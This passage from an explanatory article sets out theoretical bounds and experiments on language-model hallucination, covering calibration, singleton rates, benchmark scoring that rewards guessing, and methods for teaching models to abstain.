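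Suppose 100 birthday statements mention ten famous people eight times each and twenty other people once each. The singleton rate is 20/100, so about 20% of further statements from the same source should be about people outside these thirty. If a model trained on these statements reproduces the source's frequencies, about 20% of its statements will also be about people outside these thirty, and only about one in 365 of those will have the right date.

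Calibration here concerns the probability that the model generates a statement. Group all possible statements by that probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, its total probability equals the group's share of real text. In its simplest form, miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences between these totals. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

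$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $|F|$ is the number of true statements, $|H|$ the number of plausible false ones and $n$ the number of training documents. The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors and at most one fact per document. It also assumes that all statements missing from the data are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in real text.

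This bound is not useful for birthdays because, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term is about 0.82, far more than a singleton rate of 0.20. It works better for lunches or article citations, where the ratio of false possibilities to true ones is much larger.

This lower bound on errors does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that the training data repeat many times. Kalai and Vempala point out that most books and articles appear in more than one place, so invented references probably have some other cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

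They also show that a model can have a low log loss and still rarely make errors. Any model can be changed to output only the word "yay" 99% of the time and an ordinary document the other 1%. Less than 1% of its output is then false. The change adds at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to the log loss of a document, which is small compared with the roughly 3,000 nats of a 1,000-token text. But the new model is badly calibrated, and just making "yay" less probable would remove almost all of the added loss.

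### Judging whether a statement is valid

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general bound by comparing generating valid statements with recognising them. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

They divide the plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and assume that real text contains only valid ones. In the "Is-It-Valid" task, a classifier receives a statement that is equally likely to come from real text or to be an error picked uniformly at random, and has to decide which it is. Any language model can do this task. It accepts a statement if the probability it gives to generating it is above $1/|E|$, and otherwise rejects it. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of statements it misclassifies,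 and err the probability that the model generates an error. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the model's total probability for the statements above the threshold and their share of real text. The difference is the same for the statements below the threshold, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1.

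The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold contributes $1/(2|E|)$ to the misclassification rate, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid statements it rejects. If these make up a share $b$ of real text, they contribute $b/2$ to the misclassification rate. The model's total probability below the threshold is at least $b - \delta$. Valid statements account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, since each has probability at most $1/|E|$, so errors account for at least $b - \delta - |V|/|E|$. Adding the error probabilities from the two sides gives the bound.

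A model that has never seen a particular person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364 and the classifier rejects every date. It correctly rejects all the errors but also rejects the one valid statement, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is ½. No statement is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364 and the actual error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 0.9973.

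The comparison also covers errors that come from a weak model. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model gives "her mind" the same probability after either opening, and likewise "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time if the two openings are equally common. The bound does not depend on $\delta$, so it holds for miscalibrated models too.

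### Delta as the slope of the loss

Let $A$ be the set of statements above the threshold, $m$ the total probability the model assigns to them, and $t$ their share of real text. Then $\delta = |m - t|$. For example, if $m = 0.5$ and $t = 0.4$, then $\delta = 0.1$.

Now multiply the probability of every statement in $A$ by a factor $s$. The probabilities then sum to $1 - m + sm$, and dividing by this total normalises them. The expected log loss changes by

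$$\log(1 - m + sm) - t\log s.$$

This is the same expression as for the reweighting of whole answers by meaning, with $s$ in place of $e^{\tau}$. Its slope with respect to $s$ is

$$\frac{m}{1 - m + sm} - \frac{t}{s},$$

which equals $m - t$ at $s = 1$. The magnitude of the slope there is $\delta$.

In the example the slope is 0.1, so reducing $s$ below 1 lowers the loss. The minimum is at $s = 2/3$, where the model's total for these statements is 0.333/0.833 = 0.4. This removes the difference and lowers the loss by 0.020 nats per statement. The set of statements above the threshold may be slightly different in the corrected model, though, because some can cross $1/|E|$ when their probabilities change.

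This is the argument from local loss optimality with a single, simple correction. Kalai and colleagues conclude that $\delta$ should be small after pretraining, provided the model can approximate this kind of rescaling. They don't prove that training finds the correction, and there are reasons to doubt it. The correction jumps at the threshold, while the theorems of Błasiok and colleagues cover only smooth corrections. A model that writes one token at a time would also need to predict whether the finished statement will be above the threshold, which seems manageable for a birthday but harder for a page of text. The excess entropy that Cao and colleagues measured means that long generated texts are, on average, less probable than real ones under the same model, so the shares of each above a threshold may well differ.

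As evidence that base models are calibrated, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's multiple-choice chart for GPT-4, which doesn't measure $\delta$ for generated statements. They describe how to estimate $\delta$ by comparing the share of training samples above the threshold with the share of the model's own samples above it, but they report no such measurements. The test also requires knowing the number of plausible errors, which is clear for birthdays but very unclear for biographies.

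### A floor from the singleton rate

To apply the bound to arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues add questions and abstention. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible ones and independently of the other questions. The training text gives the correct answer with some probability and otherwise says "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is now the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. An "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

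$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$.

The central step in the proof is that training can't depend on answers missing from the data. The trained model would be the same if someone picked the answers to unseen questions after training ended. The classifier therefore misclassifies half of the cases on those questions, on average. Doubling the resulting error rate gives the full share of text that answers unseen questions, which the singleton rate estimates.

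With a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the floor is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 0.18, less $\delta$. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the proof can't guarantee that the model will make errors, but this doesn't mean small datasets are safer.

The theorem also includes a matching upper bound. An efficient method can memorise the answers it has seen, guess uniformly on unseen questions, and abstain as often as the real text does. Its $\delta$ is zero, and with probability at least 99% its error rate is no higher than the ceiling in the table.

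| Training examples | Floor for any method, before subtracting δ | Ceiling for the memorise-and-guess method |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 billion | 0.19 | 0.20 |

For large datasets, the lower and upper bounds on the error rate are nearly equal, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve in this setting.

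The errors come from questions the model has never seen, and need not involve the facts that appeared once, which it may have memorised. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This is a little loose, because the singleton rate counts training examples rather than people. In the example with thirty people, two thirds appear only once, but the singleton rate is 0.20. The error rate is also an average over questions in the proportions of the training text, so someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors.

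### Experiments with films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the singleton rate, miscalibration and errors are related in small models. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The data were film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. To vary the singleton rate, they repeated each fact a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution (one with a long tail of large values). They then sampled 10,000 training statements from the resulting set.

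Each model generated 10,000 new statements. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. A share of only 50% at a singleton rate of 100% is compatible with the theorem if miscalibration there was at least about 0.4, and Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. But the design changed the number of different facts along with the singleton rate. If every fact in a sample of 10,000 appears at least twice, the sample contains at most 5,000 different facts, which leaves a bigram model fewer ways to combine the director of one film with the genre and year of another.

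They then deliberately made the models miscalibrated by adding one extra count for every pair of neighbouring entries in some of the training statements. This made the models overconfident about those statements but left the singleton rate unchanged. In a training set of 5,000, doing this to 312 statements halved the error rate in some cases. Doing it to all the statements removed the effect, because doubling every count doesn't change the probabilities.

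The same idea had mixed results in Transformers. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2 on invented biographies with seven attributes, such as birth date, college and employer. On data with a singleton rate of 27.65%, they trained the smaller T5 normally for two thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose, and the rate of false statements fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy when prompted for a particular fact stayed roughly level, but would have kept improving without the repetition.

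| Model | Repetition at the start of training | Repetition at the end |
|---|---|---|
| T5, small and large | little or no effect on false statements | fewer false statements |
| GPT-2, medium and large | 8–10% reduction in false statements | more false statements |

Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect on any of the models. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two designs absorb repeated data differently, but they didn't test this explanation.

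The GPT-2 result is consistent with the theorem, because a lower bound allows a miscalibrated model to make more errors. But the result shows that miscalibration is an unreliable remedy. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may come to favour the repeated facts when it writes freely. The experiments support the predicted link between singletons and errors, but only in small models trained on artificial data. They also weren't entirely independent of the theory, since the paper's two listed reviewers have the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

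### Escaping the floor by abstaining

A $\delta$ of zero is easy to achieve. A model that gives every plausible statement the same probability has nothing above the threshold, so both totals are zero, even though the model is wrong almost all the time. The condition is much weaker than ordinary calibration because it concerns only one threshold. This makes the theorem stronger in one respect, because the floor applies to any model that meets the condition, even if it isn't calibrated in the ordinary sense.

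A large $\delta$ removes the lower bound on the error rate, but doesn't necessarily reduce errors. For example, a model might answer "1 January" with certainty whenever it is asked for the birthday of a person it has never seen. On those questions, the model puts all its probability above the threshold, but only about one correct answer in 365 falls there. That makes $\delta$ about 0.997, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing, even though the model is wrong 364 times out of 365.

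Kalai and colleagues describe a system that avoids all errors by abstaining. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". Suppose the training text always gives a date, and 20% of its questions concern people who aren't in the database. The system gives each of its outputs a probability of 1, so its total probability above the threshold is 1. The same outputs make up only 80% of the training text, because the system gives zero probability to the dates of people missing from the database. The difference between the two totals, $\delta$, is therefore 0.20, which exactly cancels a singleton rate of 0.20.

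By the standard of confidence calibration, the same system is perfect, because it answers with a confidence of 1 and is always right when it answers. It fails the theorem's condition only because it abstains more often than the writers of the training text did. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a model that has well-calibrated confidence in its best answer to every question, abstains whenever that confidence is low, and makes few errors. But pretraining rewards matching the frequencies of ordinary text, and this model's output would no longer match them.

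The lower bound on the error rate would also fall if the training text contained more abstentions, since only answered questions count towards the singleton rate. But people seldom write publicly that they don't know someone's birthday.

### Objections to the role of calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that calibration isn't the simplest cause of these errors. They work in Kalai and Vempala's original setting and define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data. A calibrated model must innovate if any facts are missing from the data. Whether or not it is calibrated, a model that innovates will almost certainly make errors, because it can't tell the true unseen statements from the false ones. With a probability of at least $1 - \eta$,

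$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{innovation rate} \times \Bigl(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\Bigr),$$

where $K$ is the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ the number of unseen ones. Suppose $K/|U|$ is 1 in 10,000 and a model devotes 10% of its output to unseen statements. Then, with 99% probability, at least 9.9% of its output is false.

On this account, giving up calibration prevents all errors only if the model never goes beyond its training data. This fits both the "1 January" model, which is badly calibrated but still innovates, and the database system, which abstains instead. The bound doesn't depend directly on the size of the training set, so more data would reduce the guaranteed errors only by reducing innovation.

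The result depends on the strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Birthdays violate it because once the training data contain one person's birthday, the other 364 dates for that person are certainly false, while each date for someone whose birthday is not in the data still has a 1 in 365 chance of being true. Both papers have versions that allow such differences up to a fixed factor, though these give a weaker bound. But many real facts are partly predictable. As Kalai and Vempala acknowledge, some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learned their habits could make new statements about them with fewer errors.

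In this setting, a fact is anything the source of the training text might contain. A true statement that the source would never make counts as a hallucination, so the link between innovation and error is partly a matter of definition. Das and Srivastava tried to relax this definition with n-gram models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new texts closely tracked the share that human and language-model judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether each text could be a review, so the experiment probably measured coherence more than truth.

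Other theorists have proved related limits without assuming calibration. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025), cited by Kalai and colleagues, show that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. A model can give up some of that range by abstaining on unfamiliar questions.

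### Are errors inevitable only for base models?

Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Taken literally, this is too strong. A base model that matched the true distribution perfectly would have a $\delta$ of zero and make no errors, though Kalai and colleagues note that it would need a prohibitive amount of training data. For realistic models, the claim depends on $\delta$ being small, and nobody has directly measured $\delta$ for the statements in question.

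The theorem covers every model, including post-trained ones. Post-training matters because reinforcement learning and preference training remove the reason to expect a small $\delta$, and a developer can train the model to abstain. OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate*, a web post about the paper, that errors aren't inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain.

Assistants often guess instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The researchers attribute the persistence of such guesses largely to benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

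## When to answer and when to abstain

People usually write "I don't know" when they don't know the answer. A base model that matches its training text produces the phrase about as often as it appears in that text, regardless of whether the model could answer correctly. Users, however, want an assistant to abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong.

### One question, three ways to respond

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible answers to a question. Suppose also that these probabilities are calibrated as confidence that each answer is correct, so that across many such questions the three answers are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

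If the software samples a response, it gives the first answer 60% of the time and is right in 60% of those cases. The corresponding figures are 30% for the second answer and 10% for the third, so overall it is right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. If it always gives the most probable answer, it is right 60% of the time. Under a rule that requires 75% confidence, the model abstains on all of these questions.

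The table gives the average score per question when a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0.

| Response | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty for errors | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample an answer | 46% | 54% | 0.46 | −0.08 | −1.16 |
| Give the top answer | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Abstain | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

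Sampling is never the best choice here, because the top answer is right more often than a sampled one. Whether to give the top answer or abstain depends on the penalty.

### The threshold rule

If the model's confidence in its top answer is $c$ and a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the expected score from answering is

$$c - (1-c)L,$$

which is positive when $c > L/(1+L)$. To put the break-even point at a chosen threshold $t$, set

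$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Answering then raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds $t$. Kalai and colleagues suggest thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which require penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The second penalty is misprinted as 2 in their 2025 preprint.) With a threshold of 0 there is no penalty, so the model should always guess.

The penalty is also the number of right answers worth giving up to avoid one wrong answer. If a model withholds ten answers that each have a 90% chance of being right, on average it avoids one wrong answer and loses nine right ones. With a penalty of 9, the gain and the loss cancel out.

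The *Nature* version of the paper mostly states the same rule as a credit for abstaining, with 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the penalty version, so the best decision is the same under both. Kalai and colleagues find the credit version easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the marks, test-takers should guess only if they are more than 75% likely to be right.

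The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. The next table shows the total score from applying the rule at three thresholds to the twenty answers from the first section, thirteen of which were right.

| Confidence attached to the answers | Threshold ½, penalty 1 | Threshold ⅔, penalty 2 | Threshold ¾, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (7 of 10 right) and 0.6 (6 of 10 right) | 6 | 1 | −2 |
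| 0.7 in place of every 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.65 for everything | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 if right, 0.49 if wrong | 13 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of ¾, the overconfident model gives the ten answers it rates at 0.9. Seven are right and three are wrong, so it loses 2 points and would have done better to abstain. Lowering its confidence to 0.7 would put these answers below the threshold, and the model would abstain.

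Calibration isn't enough for a good score, though. The model that assigns 0.65 to every answer is calibrated, but at a threshold of ⅔ it can't pick out the ten answers that are slightly more reliable. The model in the last row withholds thirteen right answers at the higher thresholds because it is underconfident about them. If its confidence were corrected, it would score 13 at every threshold.

An inaccurate model can still follow the rule well. OpenAI's post about the paper gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so when someone asks it a question in Māori. A model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident it should be, which is harder.

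### Two kinds of calibration

The threshold rule requires calibration in the ordinary sense, of confidence in an answer. This is compatible with the claim by Kalai and colleagues that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Their claim is about calibration over text, the condition in the previous section's theorem, which compares a model's output with what people write.

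Suppose 1,000 questions ask for people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people who don't appear in the training data. In both groups of questions, people writing answers give the right date 95% of the time and otherwise say "I don't know". The table compares their text with that of three models. The last column is $\delta$, the theorem's measure of miscalibration over text.

| Source of the answers | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | δ |
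|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 950 | 0 | 50 | – |
| Model that matches the text where it can and otherwise guesses | about 760 | about 190 | 50 | 0 |
| Model that answers only when it has seen the birthday | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0.23 |
| Model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.95 |

The guessing model abstains as often as human writers, but on the wrong questions. Forty of its fifty abstentions concern birthdays it has learned. Like the database system in the previous section, the model in the third row avoids errors by abstaining more often than the writers did. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discusses the extreme case of a model that always abstains. Such a model never errs, and its $\delta$ is close to 1.

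The guessing model and the one that answers only when it has seen the birthday can have the same confidence in their best answers, about 1 for a birthday they have seen and 1/365 for one they haven't. Both are perfectly calibrated in this sense, and they differ only in what they do when confidence is low. A model that never makes errors about arbitrary facts therefore can't match the text, at least when the data leave out many such facts. Its confidence can still be well calibrated, and in practice avoiding those errors depends on that calibration.

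Vempala, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, blurs this distinction in a talk when he cites OpenAI's technical report as an example of post-training reducing both hallucination and calibration. The report's calibration chart covers only multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain. A model could learn to abstain when its confidence is low without becoming overconfident on the questions it answers. Reducing errors therefore doesn't require the overconfidence shown in the chart, which makes the threshold rule work less well.

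Abstention makes confidence harder to measure. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.75, it will answer "I don't know" in all fifty samples on the question whose answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so an evaluator can't estimate the 0.6 from those samples. The evaluator would have to ask the model to state its confidence, use P(True), or tell the model to guess anyway.

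### How benchmarks mark "I don't know"

If a developer judges models by the share of questions they get right, abstaining is never the best response. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any test that gives each answer 1 or 0 and each abstention 0, assuming that the list of possible answers is finite and at least one would earn the point. However uncertain the model is, at least one answer then has a positive chance of being right, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

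The proof doesn't apply where "I don't know" is the correct answer. BBQ, a test of social bias, has many questions like this. In one, a Christian and a Muslim were seen running from a bombing, and the question is who likely planted the bomb. Such questions test whether a model abstains when nobody could answer from the information given, not whether it abstains when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

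To find out how common right-or-wrong marking is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025.

| Benchmark | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Choosing the right option or matching the answer exactly | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | An answer equivalent to the correct one | None |
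| Humanity's Last Exam | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| SWE-bench | A software patch that passes the tests | None |
| IFEval | Following each of several instructions | None |
| WildBench | A rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | Partial |

Nine of the ten benchmarks mark answers right or wrong, though IFEval combines several such marks into one score. WildBench, the tenth, may also favour guessing. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which could include "I don't know", scores 3 or 4, while a fair response with some factual errors scores 5 or 6.

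The ten tests were chosen for their influence, so the result doesn't mean that 90% of all benchmarks work this way. One of the leaderboards, HELM, belongs to a much larger collection that includes BBQ, and another stopped updating in 2025. Still, developers such as Google and OpenAI report results on many of these tests when they release models.

OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned earlier, show how much the marking scheme can matter. The scores in the last two columns are totals per 100 questions.

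| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, is 2 percentage points more accurate but makes almost three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 of a point per error reverses the ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, both models score below a model that always abstains, although neither was told of a penalty. o4-mini's lead in accuracy probably comes from guessing. When Kalai and colleagues later told o4-mini and GPT-5-mini always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

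By 2026 some evaluations were counting errors separately from abstentions. Anthropic used a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above 0.5. The website Live in the Future reproduces figures for AA-Omniscience that list a hallucination rate as well as accuracy.

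It is less clear whether any of the ten benchmarks had changed. The *Nature* version repeats the 2025 survey and reports no changes. Later in 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still described most benchmarks as giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, but they relied on the 2025 paper rather than a new survey.

### Confidence targets and behavioural calibration

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's engineering and medical entrance exams have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. On a question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point makes a blind guess worth zero on average. Researchers have also penalized wrong answers in tests of hallucination, mostly without telling the model about the penalty.

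Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to this practice. The first is to state the confidence target in the prompt. The prompt would instruct the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$, and would give the scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model that often abstains scores better than one that rarely does when the penalty is high, but worse when it is low, so no single model is best at every penalty unless it is always right. With a stated target, one model can do best at every target by adjusting how often it abstains.

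The second change is to add these instructions to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if every major benchmark continued to reward guessing, because abstaining lowers the score on every test that measures only accuracy. Kalai and colleagues contrast this with a model's habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which one dedicated test can discourage because dropping the word doesn't lower scores elsewhere.

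Under the desired behaviour, called behavioural calibration, a model abstains when its chance of being right is below the stated target and otherwise gives the most useful response that meets the target. It never has to state a probability. It can also meet the target by being less specific. A model that is 80% sure someone's birthday is in autumn, but has little idea of the date, could say "sometime in autumn" at a target of 0.75. A benchmark would need to give credit for such answers rather than accept only the exact date.

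An evaluator can check behavioural calibration by running the same questions at several targets. Suppose a model gives 57 right answers out of 100 when told always to guess, 45 out of 60 at a target of 0.5, and 34 out of 40 at a target of 0.75. If raising the target only makes it withhold more answers, without changing the ones it still gives, then the 40 answers it withheld at 0.5 were right 30% of the time, and the 20 more it withheld at 0.75 were right 55% of the time. The first figure is below 50% and the second is between 50% and 75%, as they should be. Checking only the accuracy of the answers given is a weaker test, because a model could be right on 77.5% of its answers at a target of 0.75 even if half of them had only a 60% chance of being right and it should have withheld them.

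Kalai and colleagues note that the targets could even be random. Suppose an examiner draws $t$ evenly between 0 and 1 and gives $t$ points for abstaining. A model answers whenever its confidence $q$ exceeds $t$, and its answer is right with probability $c$. Its expected score is

$$\int_0^q c\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = cq + \frac{1-q^2}{2}.$$

This is highest when $q = c$, and any other confidence lowers it by $(q-c)^2/2$, which is half the excess Brier score. Random targets therefore make the test a strictly proper scoring rule, like those in the section on cross-entropy, even though the model only answers or abstains.

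Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense prefer to leave the main score alone and add a calibration score beside it. They want leaderboards to include the calibration score and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw, and they consider this compatible with changing how answers are marked. Users could then see which models have reliable confidence, but guessing would still raise the main score.

Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error, which was above 70% for most models in 2025. Kalai and colleagues point out that this error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gets every question wrong has no calibration error if it reports 0% confidence each time, and a model that reports 0% confidence but gets every question right has an error of 100%.

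### Refusals, stakes and incentives

A high threshold makes an assistant less useful. At a threshold of 0.9, a model withholds every answer it rates at 0.8, and among those answers it gives up four right ones for each error it avoids. This is sensible if errors are very harmful, but many users can check an answer themselves and would rather have it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the related point that hedging is uninformative if a model does it in every response.

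The right threshold depends on the question and on who is asking. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing the meaning of an acronym with misstating how many people a lift can carry. Horokh and Rizzo note that a wrong birthday is usually harmless but could be serious if a hospital uses the date to verify a patient's treatment. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences.

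Stating the confidence threshold in a benchmark avoids this problem, because even an arbitrary threshold is fair if every model knows it. The problem remains in ordinary use, since Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely put a threshold in their prompts, so tests without one are closer to real use. A model could follow stated thresholds perfectly and still judge the stakes badly when nobody mentions them. Someone, probably the developer, has to choose a default threshold for prompts that don't state one.

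The claim that hallucinations persist because of how benchmarks are scored is harder to assess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and training methods, so they are less likely to adopt a method that reduces errors but lowers accuracy. In their experiment, a simple method of this kind lowered the accuracy of all four models tested. They also cite Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index* report, which found that hallucination benchmarks had not become widely used.

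This establishes an incentive, but not how strongly developers respond to it. Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". OpenAI evidently doesn't judge models by accuracy alone, since it released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though the model abstained on half of SimpleQA's questions and was less accurate there than an older model.

The rewards used in reinforcement learning are a more direct cause of guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and both errors and abstentions earn 0, the proof about right-or-wrong tests applies to training itself, and the model learns to guess regardless of what leaderboards measure. New marking schemes would then reduce hallucinations only if developers also changed their training rewards.

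## Experiments on teaching models to abstain

A model with well-calibrated confidence may still guess on every question, so developers need a way to turn low confidence into "I don't know". Researchers have tried several methods since 2022. These can prevent many errors, but they usually make the model withhold some correct answers too. Most work less well on questions unlike those used to fit them.

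### Filtering a model's own answers

Kadavath and colleagues had their base models judge their own answers, using the true-or-false question from which P(True) is computed. The questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K, simple arithmetic, HumanEval (programming problems) and LAMBADA (supplying a missing word in a passage).

Judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging the ready-made options in the earlier true/false tests, because its mistakes tend to be ones it rates as plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. With a general-purpose prompt, P(True) was usually near 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Almost all of the 52-billion-parameter model's arithmetic answers scored above 0.5, so discarding those below 0.5 would have removed very few. Calibration became reasonable with twenty examples from the same task.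 Showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

Kadavath and colleagues found that answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than answers in general, and that the gap grew with model size. They show the gap in charts without printed values. Accuracy among the answers that a filter keeps doesn't measure how many right answers it has removed.

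Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* to calculate both numbers. They had Qwen3-14B, a post-trained model, write one short answer to each of 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. A filter then released each answer only if the answer's score exceeded a threshold $t$ of 0.65 or 0.85. A right answer earned $1-t$, a wrong one lost $t$, and abstaining earned nothing. This is the threshold rule on a different scale.

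They compared three scores. The first was the model's P(True), and the second was P(True) after a two-parameter correction fitted on 500 other TriviaQA questions. The third came from a "selector", a copy of the model with a small set of extra weights. They trained the selector on 8,000 of the model's answers marked right or wrong, then corrected its scores in the same way. The table gives results per 100 questions, averaged over the two thresholds.

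| Score used by the filter | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Total score | NQ-Open: right | Wrong | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 45.7 | 25.3 | −7.5 | 15.0 | 35.7 | −22.9 |
| Corrected P(True) | 15.6 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6.8 | −3.1 |
| Trained selector, corrected | 26.4 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.1 | −1.2 |

On TriviaQA, the corrected P(True) avoided about 21 errors per 100 questions but withheld 30 right answers. The selector avoided the same number of errors and withheld 19 right answers. Most of its advantage came at the higher threshold, where it released 21% of its answers, 89% of them right, while the corrected P(True) released only two answers out of 2,000.

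The selector seems to have learned something that P(True) doesn't capture. When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 marked answers only to refit the P(True) correction, the result hardly changed.

On NQ-Open, even the selector scored below a system that always abstains. At a threshold of 0.85, only 66% of the answers it released were right. This was partly because the marking program accepted only exact matches with a list of answers. In a partial review of 150 responses from both datasets, 40 that the program had marked wrong were right. With those marks corrected, the selector's score on NQ-Open was still slightly below zero.

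### Predicting success before answering

A model needs an answer to judge before it can estimate P(True). Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know", from the question alone. They added a small output layer to the model and sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, they included the question in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the opposite label. They then trained the whole model on cross-entropy. For this question, cross-entropy is lowest when P(IK) is two thirds.

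The table shows how well P(IK) from the 52-billion-parameter model separated known from unknown questions, measured by AUROC. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on the first four sets |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
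| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

When the model was trained only on TriviaQA, its P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On LAMBADA, P(IK) was far too low for nearly every passage, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 0.5 would get. Adding LAMBADA to the training data reduced the score to 0.108, so the model could learn to estimate its success on these passages, but not from trivia alone.

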